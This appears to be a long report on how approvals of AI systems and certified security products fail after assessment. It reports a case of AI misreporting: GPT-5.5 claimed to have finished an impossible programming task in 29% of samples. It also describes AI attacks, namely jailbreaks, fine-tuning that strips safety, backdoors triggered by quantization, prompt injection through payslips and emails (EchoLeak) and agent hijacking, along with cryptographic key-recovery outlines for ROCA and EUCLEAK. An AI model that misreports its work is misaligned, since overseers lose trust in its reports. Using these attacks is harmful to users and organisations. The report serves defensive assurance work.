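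According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the institute's experts needed six hours in 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. That can't be compared directly with the seven hours above, because the topic was different. It matters more for an approval that the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI had changed the safeguards several times, but the version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem. OpenAI's other outside testers confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found and verified earlier. Blocking known jailbreaks is a reasonable minimum, but it is a test against a fixed list, like the tests that the twelve defences passed.

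The institute expects a novice to take far longer than the six or seven hours experts needed, and a bank might reasonably decide that few of its loan applicants are experts. But bounty participants spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the contrast suggests that the total hours of testing mean little unless readers know who did the testing.

### Fine-tuning

In the other group of experiments, the attacks stay roughly the same while the system changes. The practical question is whether a team that reran the old test would notice a loss of security.

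Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples from their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that this can undo a developer's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and removed much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, though less, so honest customers can weaken them by accident.

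Later studies found similar results in models newer than GPT-3.5. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, used a single training prompt to remove the safety training from fifteen models with published weights.

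Running the original refusal test again would have revealed the damage that Qi and colleagues found, but the danger is that nobody runs it. A company that fine-tunes a model to fill in forms will test how well it fills in forms, and will see an improvement. In one of Betley's experiments, even a test for the bad behaviour would have missed it unless the tester knew to include a particular trigger in the prompt.

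### Compressed weights

Storing a model's weights with fewer digits makes the model cheaper to run. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared several ways of compressing language models, including this one. Models stored with 4 bits per weight behaved about as safely as the originals. At 3 bits, safety and fairness tended to suffer markedly, and removing half of the weights also did a lot of damage. According to the paper, ordinary performance tests do not reveal these losses. Repeating the original safety tests on the compressed model should catch them.

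Compression can also trigger harmful behaviour that an attacker planted. Suppose it rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-size models then become the same compressed model. Egashira and colleagues (2024) used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* to build models that behaved well at full size but, once a user had compressed them, behaved badly, for instance by writing insecure code. Testing the full-size model, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the problem.

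A customer of a hosted model may never learn that the provider has started to compress it.

### A new version of the model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports how successive models did on the same tests of whether they follow OpenAI's rules on cyber requests. On hard cases drawn from real use, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate doubled. On artificial cases, the share of acceptable responses rose slightly, from 97.3% to 97.5%.

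OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so neither figure describes typical conversations. It had also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals in the new model, which may account for some of the drop. OpenAI uses a second layer of monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals. But a customer who had approved GPT-5.4 using the artificial cases, then repeated them on the new version, would have concluded that it was slightly safer.

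The evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 was about as honest as earlier models on most of the company's tests of covert behaviour. But on an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

The UK AI Security Institute found hardly any relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public attack contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the filter monitoring it has not improved as well, for example when the model can interpret a language or code that the filter cannot.

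Some filters work only with the model they were built for. In Cunningham's final version, the first filter, which uses little compute, works on the internal activity of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic replaced that model, it would have to rebuild the filter, and a bug bounty that found no successful attacks on the old model and filter would be little evidence that the new pair was secure.

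### Added documents and tools

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer*, put the same harmful questions to eleven models with and without retrieved documents. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with documents. Such increases could happen even when the documents were harmless and the model was safe without them. Repeating the original test would have revealed the problem only if the testers had connected the documents first. Some existing automatic attacks also worked less well with documents attached, so a team that relied on those attacks could have been falsely reassured.

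Tools let a hijacked model take actions as well as produce bad text. In the office simulation that Nasr and colleagues used to test several of the twelve defences, the attacker's goals included actions such as inviting a stranger into a company's chat system. An earlier test of the model's text would include no such case, so repeating it would not detect these attacks.

Better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in late 2024, the best outside software for running a model as a programming agent raised success on a standard set of coding problems by almost 40% over the best model with basic software. A developer that approved a model for release because its hacking ability was low with the basic software would have tested a weaker system than the one people ended up using.

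### CaMeL

All the defences described so far depend on a model recognizing an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) assumes that the model will sometimes miss one. The paper's system, CaMeL, splits the work between two models and ordinary software.

One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed to carry it out. The other model extracts facts from the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks a set of written rules before passing a value to a tool.

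Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant to copy the address from a payslip into the customer's record. The program has three steps: open the payslip, extract the address, and update the address field. A hidden line in the payslip about cancelling a debt cannot add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the program never read the payslip. The applicant could still plant a false address, so the bank could write a rule requiring an officer to confirm any value that comes from an uploaded file.

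On AgentDojo, the office simulation mentioned above, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It loses about 1 in 12 of the tasks the undefended system could do. This seems a small loss for a bank, although some of those tasks might be the ones its staff wanted.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's own request is trustworthy, so it does not stop jailbreaks and would not help an officer who pasted an applicant's letter into the request. Somebody also has to write sensible rules and keep them up to date. If the rules require confirmation too often, people will click without reading. Information may still leak through side channels, much as it did from processors in the Spectre attacks. CaMeL also does not guarantee that text is true, so a hidden instruction could still make a summary misleading as long as it caused no forbidden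 action.

Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their twelve defences, although several of these researchers had helped to design it. CaMeL's main advantage for an approval is that its guarantee does not depend on the model's weights. A new model may write worse programs or misread more payslips, but a payslip still cannot add a step to a program. The bank would have to review this part of the approval when it changed a rule, a tool or the software that runs the programs.

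### The loan assistant again

After the provider's update in March, the bank's cheapest check is to repeat its January attacks. The GPT-5.5 figures suggest testing with real conversations, with customers' details removed, as well as invented ones, because results on the two can move in opposite directions. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running such tests continuously, much like the bank's nightly test questions, but their paper is a consultancy's strategy and includes no experiment measuring how much this catches.

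Rerunning the January attacks will reveal any that the old model resisted and the new one doesn't, but it won't show whether other attacks would work. Someone who knows how the filter works should therefore attack the new model too. They should try languages and formats that the old model handled badly, because the new model may now understand requests in them that the filter can't catch. The bank should connect the document store during the test and ask the provider whether it has compressed or fine-tuned the model, though the provider may not answer.

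The security team should reach a different conclusion about the May tool, because adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences that a bank could buy or copy from a paper. The team should assume that a payslip will eventually cause the model to request a change that no officer wanted, and decide what should happen then. A filter that blocks most hidden instructions would reduce such requests, but it can't be the reason for accepting the tool.

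With a design like CaMeL, the team could defend the narrower claim that no text in an uploaded file can start a change to a debt. That claim would still hold after the next model update. It would not cover the misleading summaries that the team tolerated in January, and an officer who believed one could still approve the wrong loan.

### Real attackers

None of these experiments measured how often criminals attack deployed systems. Contestants attack because somebody offers a prize or asks them to, and they stop when the contest ends. A benchmark's 96% success rate covers only cases in which somebody attacked, so the bank can't use it to estimate whether it will receive one hostile payslip a year or fifty a day.

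Laboratory conditions also make attacks easier in some ways and harder in others than they would be in real use. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. But the challenge lasted seven days, and real attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale.

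The benefit to an attacker is just as uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that getting a model to comply may not indicate the level of risk, because the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, then repeated them using two attacks that disguise the request. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Lower accuracy on science questions would not hinder a dishonest loan applicant who only needs to alter one record.

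Anthropic ran its final filter silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This figure does not measure the attack rate, because it includes harmless questions that the filter misjudged and omits any attacks that got past it. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to separate attackers from harmless users, such as chemistry students.

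## Records of certified products later found vulnerable

Bug bounties and benchmarks last for days or months, whereas Common Criteria schemes have issued certificates since about 2000. Anyone can look up which version of a product a laboratory examined and when, so researchers can check how often certified products later turned out to have flaws.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) checked every certificate on the official Common Criteria website, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. The paper's software also collects certificates under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but the analysis of flaws covers only Common Criteria certificates.

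### Matching certificates to published flaws

Nobody keeps a public list of certified products with known flaws, so the researchers had to combine the certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of published flaws that lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. The two sources often name the same product differently.

Their program accepts a match only if the vendor is identical, the first two parts of the version number agree, and the names are similar. It measures similarity by how many characters must be added or deleted to turn one name into the other. It then counts every flaw listed for the matching entry as a flaw in the certified product.

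Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches. The researchers had tuned the program to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing some real ones, and they did not measure how many it missed.

The program still overcounts some flaws and misses others. If the database lists version 5.1 as vulnerable, the program also marks version 5.1.2 as vulnerable, even though the vendor may have released it to fix the problem. It also counts flaws in parts of the product that the laboratory never examined. The researchers defend this choice because buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. The program misses many other flaws because they never reach the database. Smart cards are the worst case, with only two distinct flaws listed across 23 certificates, because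 their makers mostly report problems through other channels.

### How many certified products had known flaws

The program linked 362 certificates to a total of 3,114 published flaws. That is about 7% of all certificates, but 53% of the 684 certified products for which the program could find a database entry. Neither percentage is a true failure rate. The 7% figure counts every product missing from the database as sound. The 53% figure excludes those products, and a product often gets an entry precisely because someone has reported a flaw in it.

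About 59% of the flaws became public after the certification date. A certificate applies to a fixed version of a product, so nearly all of these flaws must have been present when the laboratory examined it, even if no one could have found them then.

The other 41% were public before certification, when a search of public sources should have found them. Some of these are probably false alarms, since a vendor may have patched the product without the certification documents recording it. But at least one case looks genuine, because the vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before it.

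Certificates also tend to stay in force after a flaw becomes known. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, probably because someone ended them early, and only two of those products had a known flaw. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product with a valid certificate has no known flaws.

### Whether higher assurance levels helped

Many schemes grade evaluations by assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more detailed design documents and more testing, and costs the vendor more. If the extra work finds flaws, products certified at higher levels should have fewer and less severe flaws after certification.

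The researchers tested this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that a higher assurance level always went with fewer or milder flaws. The correlation between assurance level and the number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between assurance level and the flaws' average severity was −0.28. Some individual requirements had slightly stronger correlations with severity, including vulnerability assessment (−0.34) and the developer's control over versions and components (−0.35). The paper calls these relationships strong, but a correlation of −0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation in the severity rankings.

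The correlations have other limitations. The analysis excludes smart cards because the database covers them poorly, but smart cards and their chips hold many of the highest assurance levels. The correlations also do not account for product type. An operating system contains far more code than a device that only passes data in one direction, and the two may differ in both their assurance levels and their flaws for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

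Differences in reporting may matter too. Some certificates include requirements for how the vendor must receive reports of flaws and fix them. Products with stricter such requirements had slightly more published flaws, with a correlation of 0.06. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they do not discuss this one, but by their figures it is unlikely to be chance. The simplest explanation is that vendors with a good process for handling flaws publish more of them. If so, a low count could mean either that the product is secure or that the vendor publishes few of its flaws.

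The study has no matched group of uncertified products, so it can't establish whether certification makes products safer. Its closest comparison is with open-source software, where earlier research had found much the same kinds of mistakes, such as letting a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. That comparison doesn't cover how common the mistakes are. Researchers may also pay more attention to certified products because governments and banks depend on them, which would make these products look worse than similar ones that nobody has studied.

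### ROCA

The most thoroughly documented failure occurred in chips that had passed demanding evaluations. The chips generated RSA keys, which can sign documents or decrypt messages. Each key starts with two large secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out p and q from N, so the chip has to choose the primes at random from an enormous range.

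Infineon, a German chip maker, used a shortcut in its software library to choose primes for keys. For 2048-bit keys, a common size, the library multiplied all the primes from 2 to 701 to get a number L. It considered only candidates that left the same remainder as some power of 65,537 when divided by L. This saved time because no candidate was divisible by any prime up to 701, but it also ruled out nearly all the primes the chip could have chosen.

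The restriction shows up in the public key, N. For example, 65,537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 37, and the powers of 10 leave only 10, 26 or 1. An Infineon N therefore always leaves one of those three remainders, while an ordinary N can leave any of 36. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) applies the same test using the product of 2, 11, 37, 97 and 331. Infineon keys leave only 6 different remainders, compared with about 11.4 million possible for ordinary keys, so anyone could pick out the weak keys from a large collection almost instantly.

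Breaking a key took more work. Mathematicians had shown by 1998 how to find p efficiently from its remainder after division by a known number, if that number is larger than about the fourth root of N. L is much larger than this, so an attacker can use a smaller divisor of L instead, which leaves fewer possible remainders to try. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the discoverers' own account, puts the worst-case cost on rented computers at $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. The average cost is half that.

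Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, but the researchers did not find it until the end of January 2017. They found it by generating many keys on smart cards and studying the keys' statistics, without taking a chip apart or reading Infineon's code. The central method was already 14 years old in 2012, so it looks like a skilled attacker could have found the flaw on the day of approval.

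It is hard to count the evaluations that missed the ROCA flaw. The sec-certs program links 16 certificates directly to ROCA and finds 119 more that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 may mention a vulnerable product even though the product they certify doesn't contain it. But a smart card's evaluators often rely on the existing certificate for its chip, so a flaw missed in the chip can pass through many later approvals without anyone examining the key generation again. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), the paper by ROCA's discoverers, estimates that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

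Infineon defended itself by saying that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the function and that the certification had revealed no mathematical weakness. Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI never requested a justification for the unusual method, or received a faulty one and failed to notice. They report that BSI did not answer a journalist's questions. They also repeat the discoverers' complaint that evaluators give credit to products whose designs are hard for attackers to obtain. For ROCA this credit was a mistake, because an attacker needed only public keys. Secrecy may instead have delayed outside mathematicians from recognizing the problem.

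In 2013, Bernstein and other researchers had already broken 184 keys from government-issued smart cards whose makers also advertised stringent certifications. Those keys were weak because of faulty random numbers, whereas the Infineon chips used good random numbers but a bad method of turning them into primes.

### From disclosure to the Estonian ID cards

The researchers who found the vulnerability reported it to Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Estonia, whose citizens use their ID cards to sign contracts and vote online, did not realize that its cards were affected until the end of August. According to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed to have warned Estonia in June, but Estonian agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

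The certification records show how a warning about some vulnerable products could fail to identify others. On 20 June an Austrian organization sent EU governments a memo that named two affected products. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from those products to their chips, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different certified chip. Both chips contained the same software library, but finding that link took an expert who understood the weakness well enough to search for the library's version number.

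The public announcement on 16 October left out the details of the attack to give people time to replace their keys, but the omission gave them very little extra time. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part-time, they had attack software that ran 5% to 25% faster than the discoverers' version. They stress that they had a head start from the announcement and a tool the discoverers had released for detecting weak keys.

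On 3 November Estonia suspended the electronic functions of 760,000 cards. By 8 December it had updated about 330,000 of the roughly 800,000 affected cards, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a statement by the country's Information System Authority (RIA). The suspension came nine months after the first private warning, even though the government could update the cards remotely and had a strong reason to hurry.

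Sources disagree about whether anyone exploited the flaw. In RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, an official said that, to the authority's knowledge, nobody's digital identity had been abused. Bernstein and Lange guess that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and were using it quietly, but they offer no direct evidence. A signature forged with a stolen key is mathematically identical to a real one, so the lack of known victims doesn't prove that the flaw went unused.

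### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche published another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, called EUCLEAK. It concerns ECDSA, a different method of making digital signatures. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, and r, s and n are public. An attacker who learns k for just one signature can rearrange the equation to get d = (s × k − h) / r mod n and then sign anything as the owner.

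Calculating k⁻¹, called a modular inversion, should take the same time for every k. In Infineon's library the time varied, so precise measurements gave clues to the secret number. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, an attacker needs the device itself, expensive equipment, special software and considerable skill. A thief who steals a random key fob is unlikely to manage it, but evaluations of security chips are supposed to consider attackers with such skill and equipment. Unlike ROCA, the flaw did not let anyone break keys remotely.

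Some products that BSI had certified contained the flaw and met the security criteria only with new software. BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon chips that protect keys in computers. It said that German ID cards were not vulnerable, but it was still analysing other products based on the same chips and libraries when heise online asked. BSI relies on each manufacturer to inform its customers. It acknowledged that some products can be updated while others "may need to be handled in accordance with risk management", which can mean continuing to use a device with a known weakness.

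A bank that buys an AI assistant is in much the same position as Estonia was. It knows the product's name but may not know which model the supplier adapted or which other products use that model. If someone publishes a jailbreak for the underlying model, the warning may name only the original developer, and the bank may not realize that its assistant is affected.

### Three reasons why certificates fail in use

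Patel's taxonomy sorts the ways Common Criteria evaluations go wrong into nine classes, E1 to E9. Classes E7 to E9 explain most of the failures described here. The taxonomy gives no estimate of how often each cause occurs.

E7 is limited vulnerability analysis. The rules can specify a functional test step by step, but not how to find a flaw that nobody knows about. How deeply the evaluators look depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time remaining. Even known flaws can be missed, because evaluators search for them by name. If they don't know that a device contains an old encryption library, they won't look up that library's flaws. Patel recommends that vendors give the laboratory a full list of components and check it against public databases themselves before the evaluation starts. He adds that E7 is the class furthest from his own experience as an evaluator.

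A complete list of components would have made it much easier to find the products affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK once those flaws were known. It would not have exposed the flaws themselves, because nobody had published them yet.

Evaluators can also leave an attack untested because they accept an assumption that rules it out. For one certified network camera, the evaluators accepted that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network, so they probably never tested the camera's network interface.

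E8 is guidance that is wrong or that nobody reads. The instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration are often in a separate supplement. Administrators work from the ordinary manual and may run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some instructions also omit the step that saves a setting permanently, so the device loses the evaluated configuration at the next restart but still seems to work normally.

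Manufacturers can make the same mistake with each other's products. In 2019 researchers announced Minerva, a group of timing flaws, one of which affected a smart card certified in 2012. The card used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's documents, the fast functions had no protection against attacks that measure a chip's power consumption. The card's makers probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate about the library, and a reader of the documents for both the library and the card could have spotted the danger, but the laboratory that evaluated the card evidently did not.

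E9 is drift after certification, which assurance continuity is supposed to limit. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public since certification. In one, the vendor had changed only the manual, to keep a vulnerable feature from being turned on when it was off by default. If Patel is right that few administrators read this guidance, the change did more to preserve the certificate than to protect customers. Several other updates dismissed a flaw as outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons given in a confidential report that customers could not check.

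Patel points out that a product team can prevent bad guidance by having someone follow the instructions on a new device. The team can't prevent E7 or E9 on its own, because they result from how certification works.

### What faster attackers would change

Most of the certificates in these records date from a time when people had to search for flaws largely by hand. AI models now do some of that work. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system, although a developer's own test does not measure what attackers achieve. If such tools become common, old products will probably lose their security faster than these records suggest.

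Anderson's example of the attacker Paddy and the defender Brian illustrates the possible effect. Paddy needed about 1,000 hours to find one of the million bugs, and Brian had a 1% chance of finding that same bug within a year. If new tools made both of them 100 times faster, Paddy would at first find a bug in about 10 hours, and Brian would have a 63% chance of finding any particular bug within a year. If Brian repaired every bug he found, Paddy's average search would take about 27 hours after one year and nearly 1,500 hours after five, which is longer than before the tools existed.

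The factor of 100 is invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that repairs add no new bugs. Only customers who install the repairs benefit from Brian's work. A customer whose contract requires it to keep the certified version for five years still has all one million bugs, and Paddy still needs only 10 hours to find one.

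## Cases of AI systems that failed after assessment

Nobody keeps a public record of approved AI systems like the one for Common Criteria certificates. The evidence consists of individual cases, and most details come from the companies that built the systems or the researchers who broke them.

Sometimes an approved AI system fails in a part that the approval never covered, though people had assumed it did. Such a failure doesn't mean that the approval was wrong or out of date.

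### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Microsoft began selling it to businesses in November 2023, and the approval in this case was Microsoft's own decision to release it. Microsoft had expected that outsiders might hide instructions in an email and had built several defences. One was a filter that looked for such instructions, and another removed links from Copilot's answers.

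In January 2025 the security research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could get past these defences. The attack could extract any data Copilot was working with at the time, whatever the user did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral describe it in *EchoLeak* as a chain of several bypasses.

Microsoft finished fixing the Copilot flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft hosts Copilot, but they had no way of knowing about the danger for about four months after Microsoft received the report. Copilot's default settings had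 left them exposed, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* pointed out.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs had presented it as a new technique, which would suggest that attackers had learned something since the release. Willison's reading is more convincing, because Microsoft had built defences against this kind of attack, though they were weaker than it believed. EchoLeak was therefore a latent flaw in something the approval covered.

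It is harder to tell how long the flaw had been there. Microsoft updates Copilot continuously, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has a dash in place of the affected version number. A customer that approved Copilot in 2024 couldn't tell from this record whether the version it tested was vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues' method of matching certificates to flaws by version number wouldn't work here either.

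Willison explains that such attacks can succeed when an assistant has three things together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The loan assistant has the first two, since it reads customer records and applicants' payslips. It may also have the third, depending on details such as whether the officers' chat window can load anything from the internet. The bank's security team could have checked that in January without testing the model.

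### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It can operate a computer and use websites for someone, including sites where that person is logged in. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, before the release OpenAI gave 40 hours of testing time to 16 security researchers with PhDs, who found seven universal exploits.

The UK AI Security Institute had also been attacking the product's safeguards against biological misuse since May. It reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that this continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testers who had examined only the model would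 probably have missed them.

OpenAI gave the institute advantages that ordinary attackers lack. The testers had versions of the model with some guardrails removed, could read the automatic monitors' reasoning, and didn't have to worry about bans. According to Anderson's later paper, testing should help most in this situation. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute could get past the full set of safeguards only with sophisticated techniques, and it set off many alarms while developing them.

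The US testing center CAISI also had early access to OpenAI's agent, which it used to learn how the agent worked. It attacked the agent after release and found two new flaws within two months. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

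CAISI's testers at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They changed their minds after combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time.

Reviewers often put off fixing a weakness because another layer makes it harmless. CAISI's result suggests they should be wary of doing so when that layer depends on a language model recognizing an attack. The loan assistant had a similar combination of weaknesses. It may have been vulnerable to prompt injection, and its "read-only" account could write to one table. A hidden line in a payslip might therefore have caused it to alter a record months before anyone added the May tool.

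CAISI found latent flaws in a product that OpenAI had approved for release as a whole. This did not contradict the institute's months of work on biological misuse, which examined users who attack the system, whereas CAISI examined outsiders who attack the user.

After the two flaws were fixed, the security company Zenity reported another on 4 June 2026, in ChatGPT's workspace agents. An attacker could use it to run an agent that was hidden from the user and had access to services the user had already connected. OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek.

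### LiteLLM and its certifications

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. A bank might use it to connect an assistant to a model provider. In March 2026 LiteLLM's website advertised two security approvals, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's opinion of a company's controls, such as how it manages access to its systems. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an adequate system for managing information security. Neither establishes that a particular release of the software is safe.

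On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM's team and an outside company then checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack partly by luck, when a mistake in the malware crashed their system. With more careful code, the attackers might have had longer. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48, which doesn't quite fit LiteLLM's account. Either PyPI acted before the researchers noticed anything, or people could download the malware for more than an hour.

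TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website was still displaying both security certifications on 25 March. LiteLLM had obtained them with the help of Delve, a startup that uses AI to automate compliance work. Delve was facing accusations that it had misled customers about their compliance and generated fake data. According to TechInformed, Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that it did not conduct audits and that independent licensed auditors wrote the final reports. It also offered its customers free re-audits. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again.

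Regardless of who is right about Delve, even a flawless audit could not have covered the malicious versions, because they didn't exist yet. Customers who took the badges as evidence that the download was safe had misread them. An audit might have covered how LiteLLM protected the credentials it used to publish software, which was closer to the cause. It isn't clear whether the auditors looked at this, or whether a better audit would have made the credentials harder to steal.

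Customers who installed the malicious versions were then running a system that nobody had approved. A bank whose servers automatically fetched the newest release could have installed the malware within minutes, while a bank that had locked the version number in January would have been safe. Waiting even one day before installing a routine update would also have been enough to avoid the malware. Such a delay is in tension with advice to patch quickly, although GCSB's two-day target, for example, is for critical patches.

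### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government forced it off the market three days later. The model had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its approval depended on its safeguards, mainly filters that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model.

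Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test, and that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Anthropic therefore claimed only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet and that any jailbreak would be narrow or expensive to develop.

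On Friday, 12 June, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. This appears to be the suspension that the Congressional Research Service mentioned in its briefing.

The reason was a security finding, although Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

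Whether this was a failure is disputed. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. It had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In its view, the Amazon technique bypassed the filters only within this margin. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

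The point about recalls is strong, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported breaking every system it tested. The comparison with weaker models is less conclusive because it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The same technique might have worked on harder targets where a weaker model would have failed. Anthropic says the technique revealed no such ability, but Anthropic had the most to gain from that conclusion.

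Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. That figure covers one known technique, so, like any test against a fixed list, it doesn't measure how well the filter blocks techniques outside the list. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also noted.

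Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026). In effect, the government had revoked a release and then re-approved it. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the suspension, did not give officials this power, so they used export law. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

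If the Amazon finding was a flaw, it was already present but undetected at launch, since attackers had hardly had time to learn anything new in three days. Both sides seem to have agreed about what the researchers did but disagreed about how bad it was, and more testing before the launch would not have settled that. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, though officials could still score it differently.

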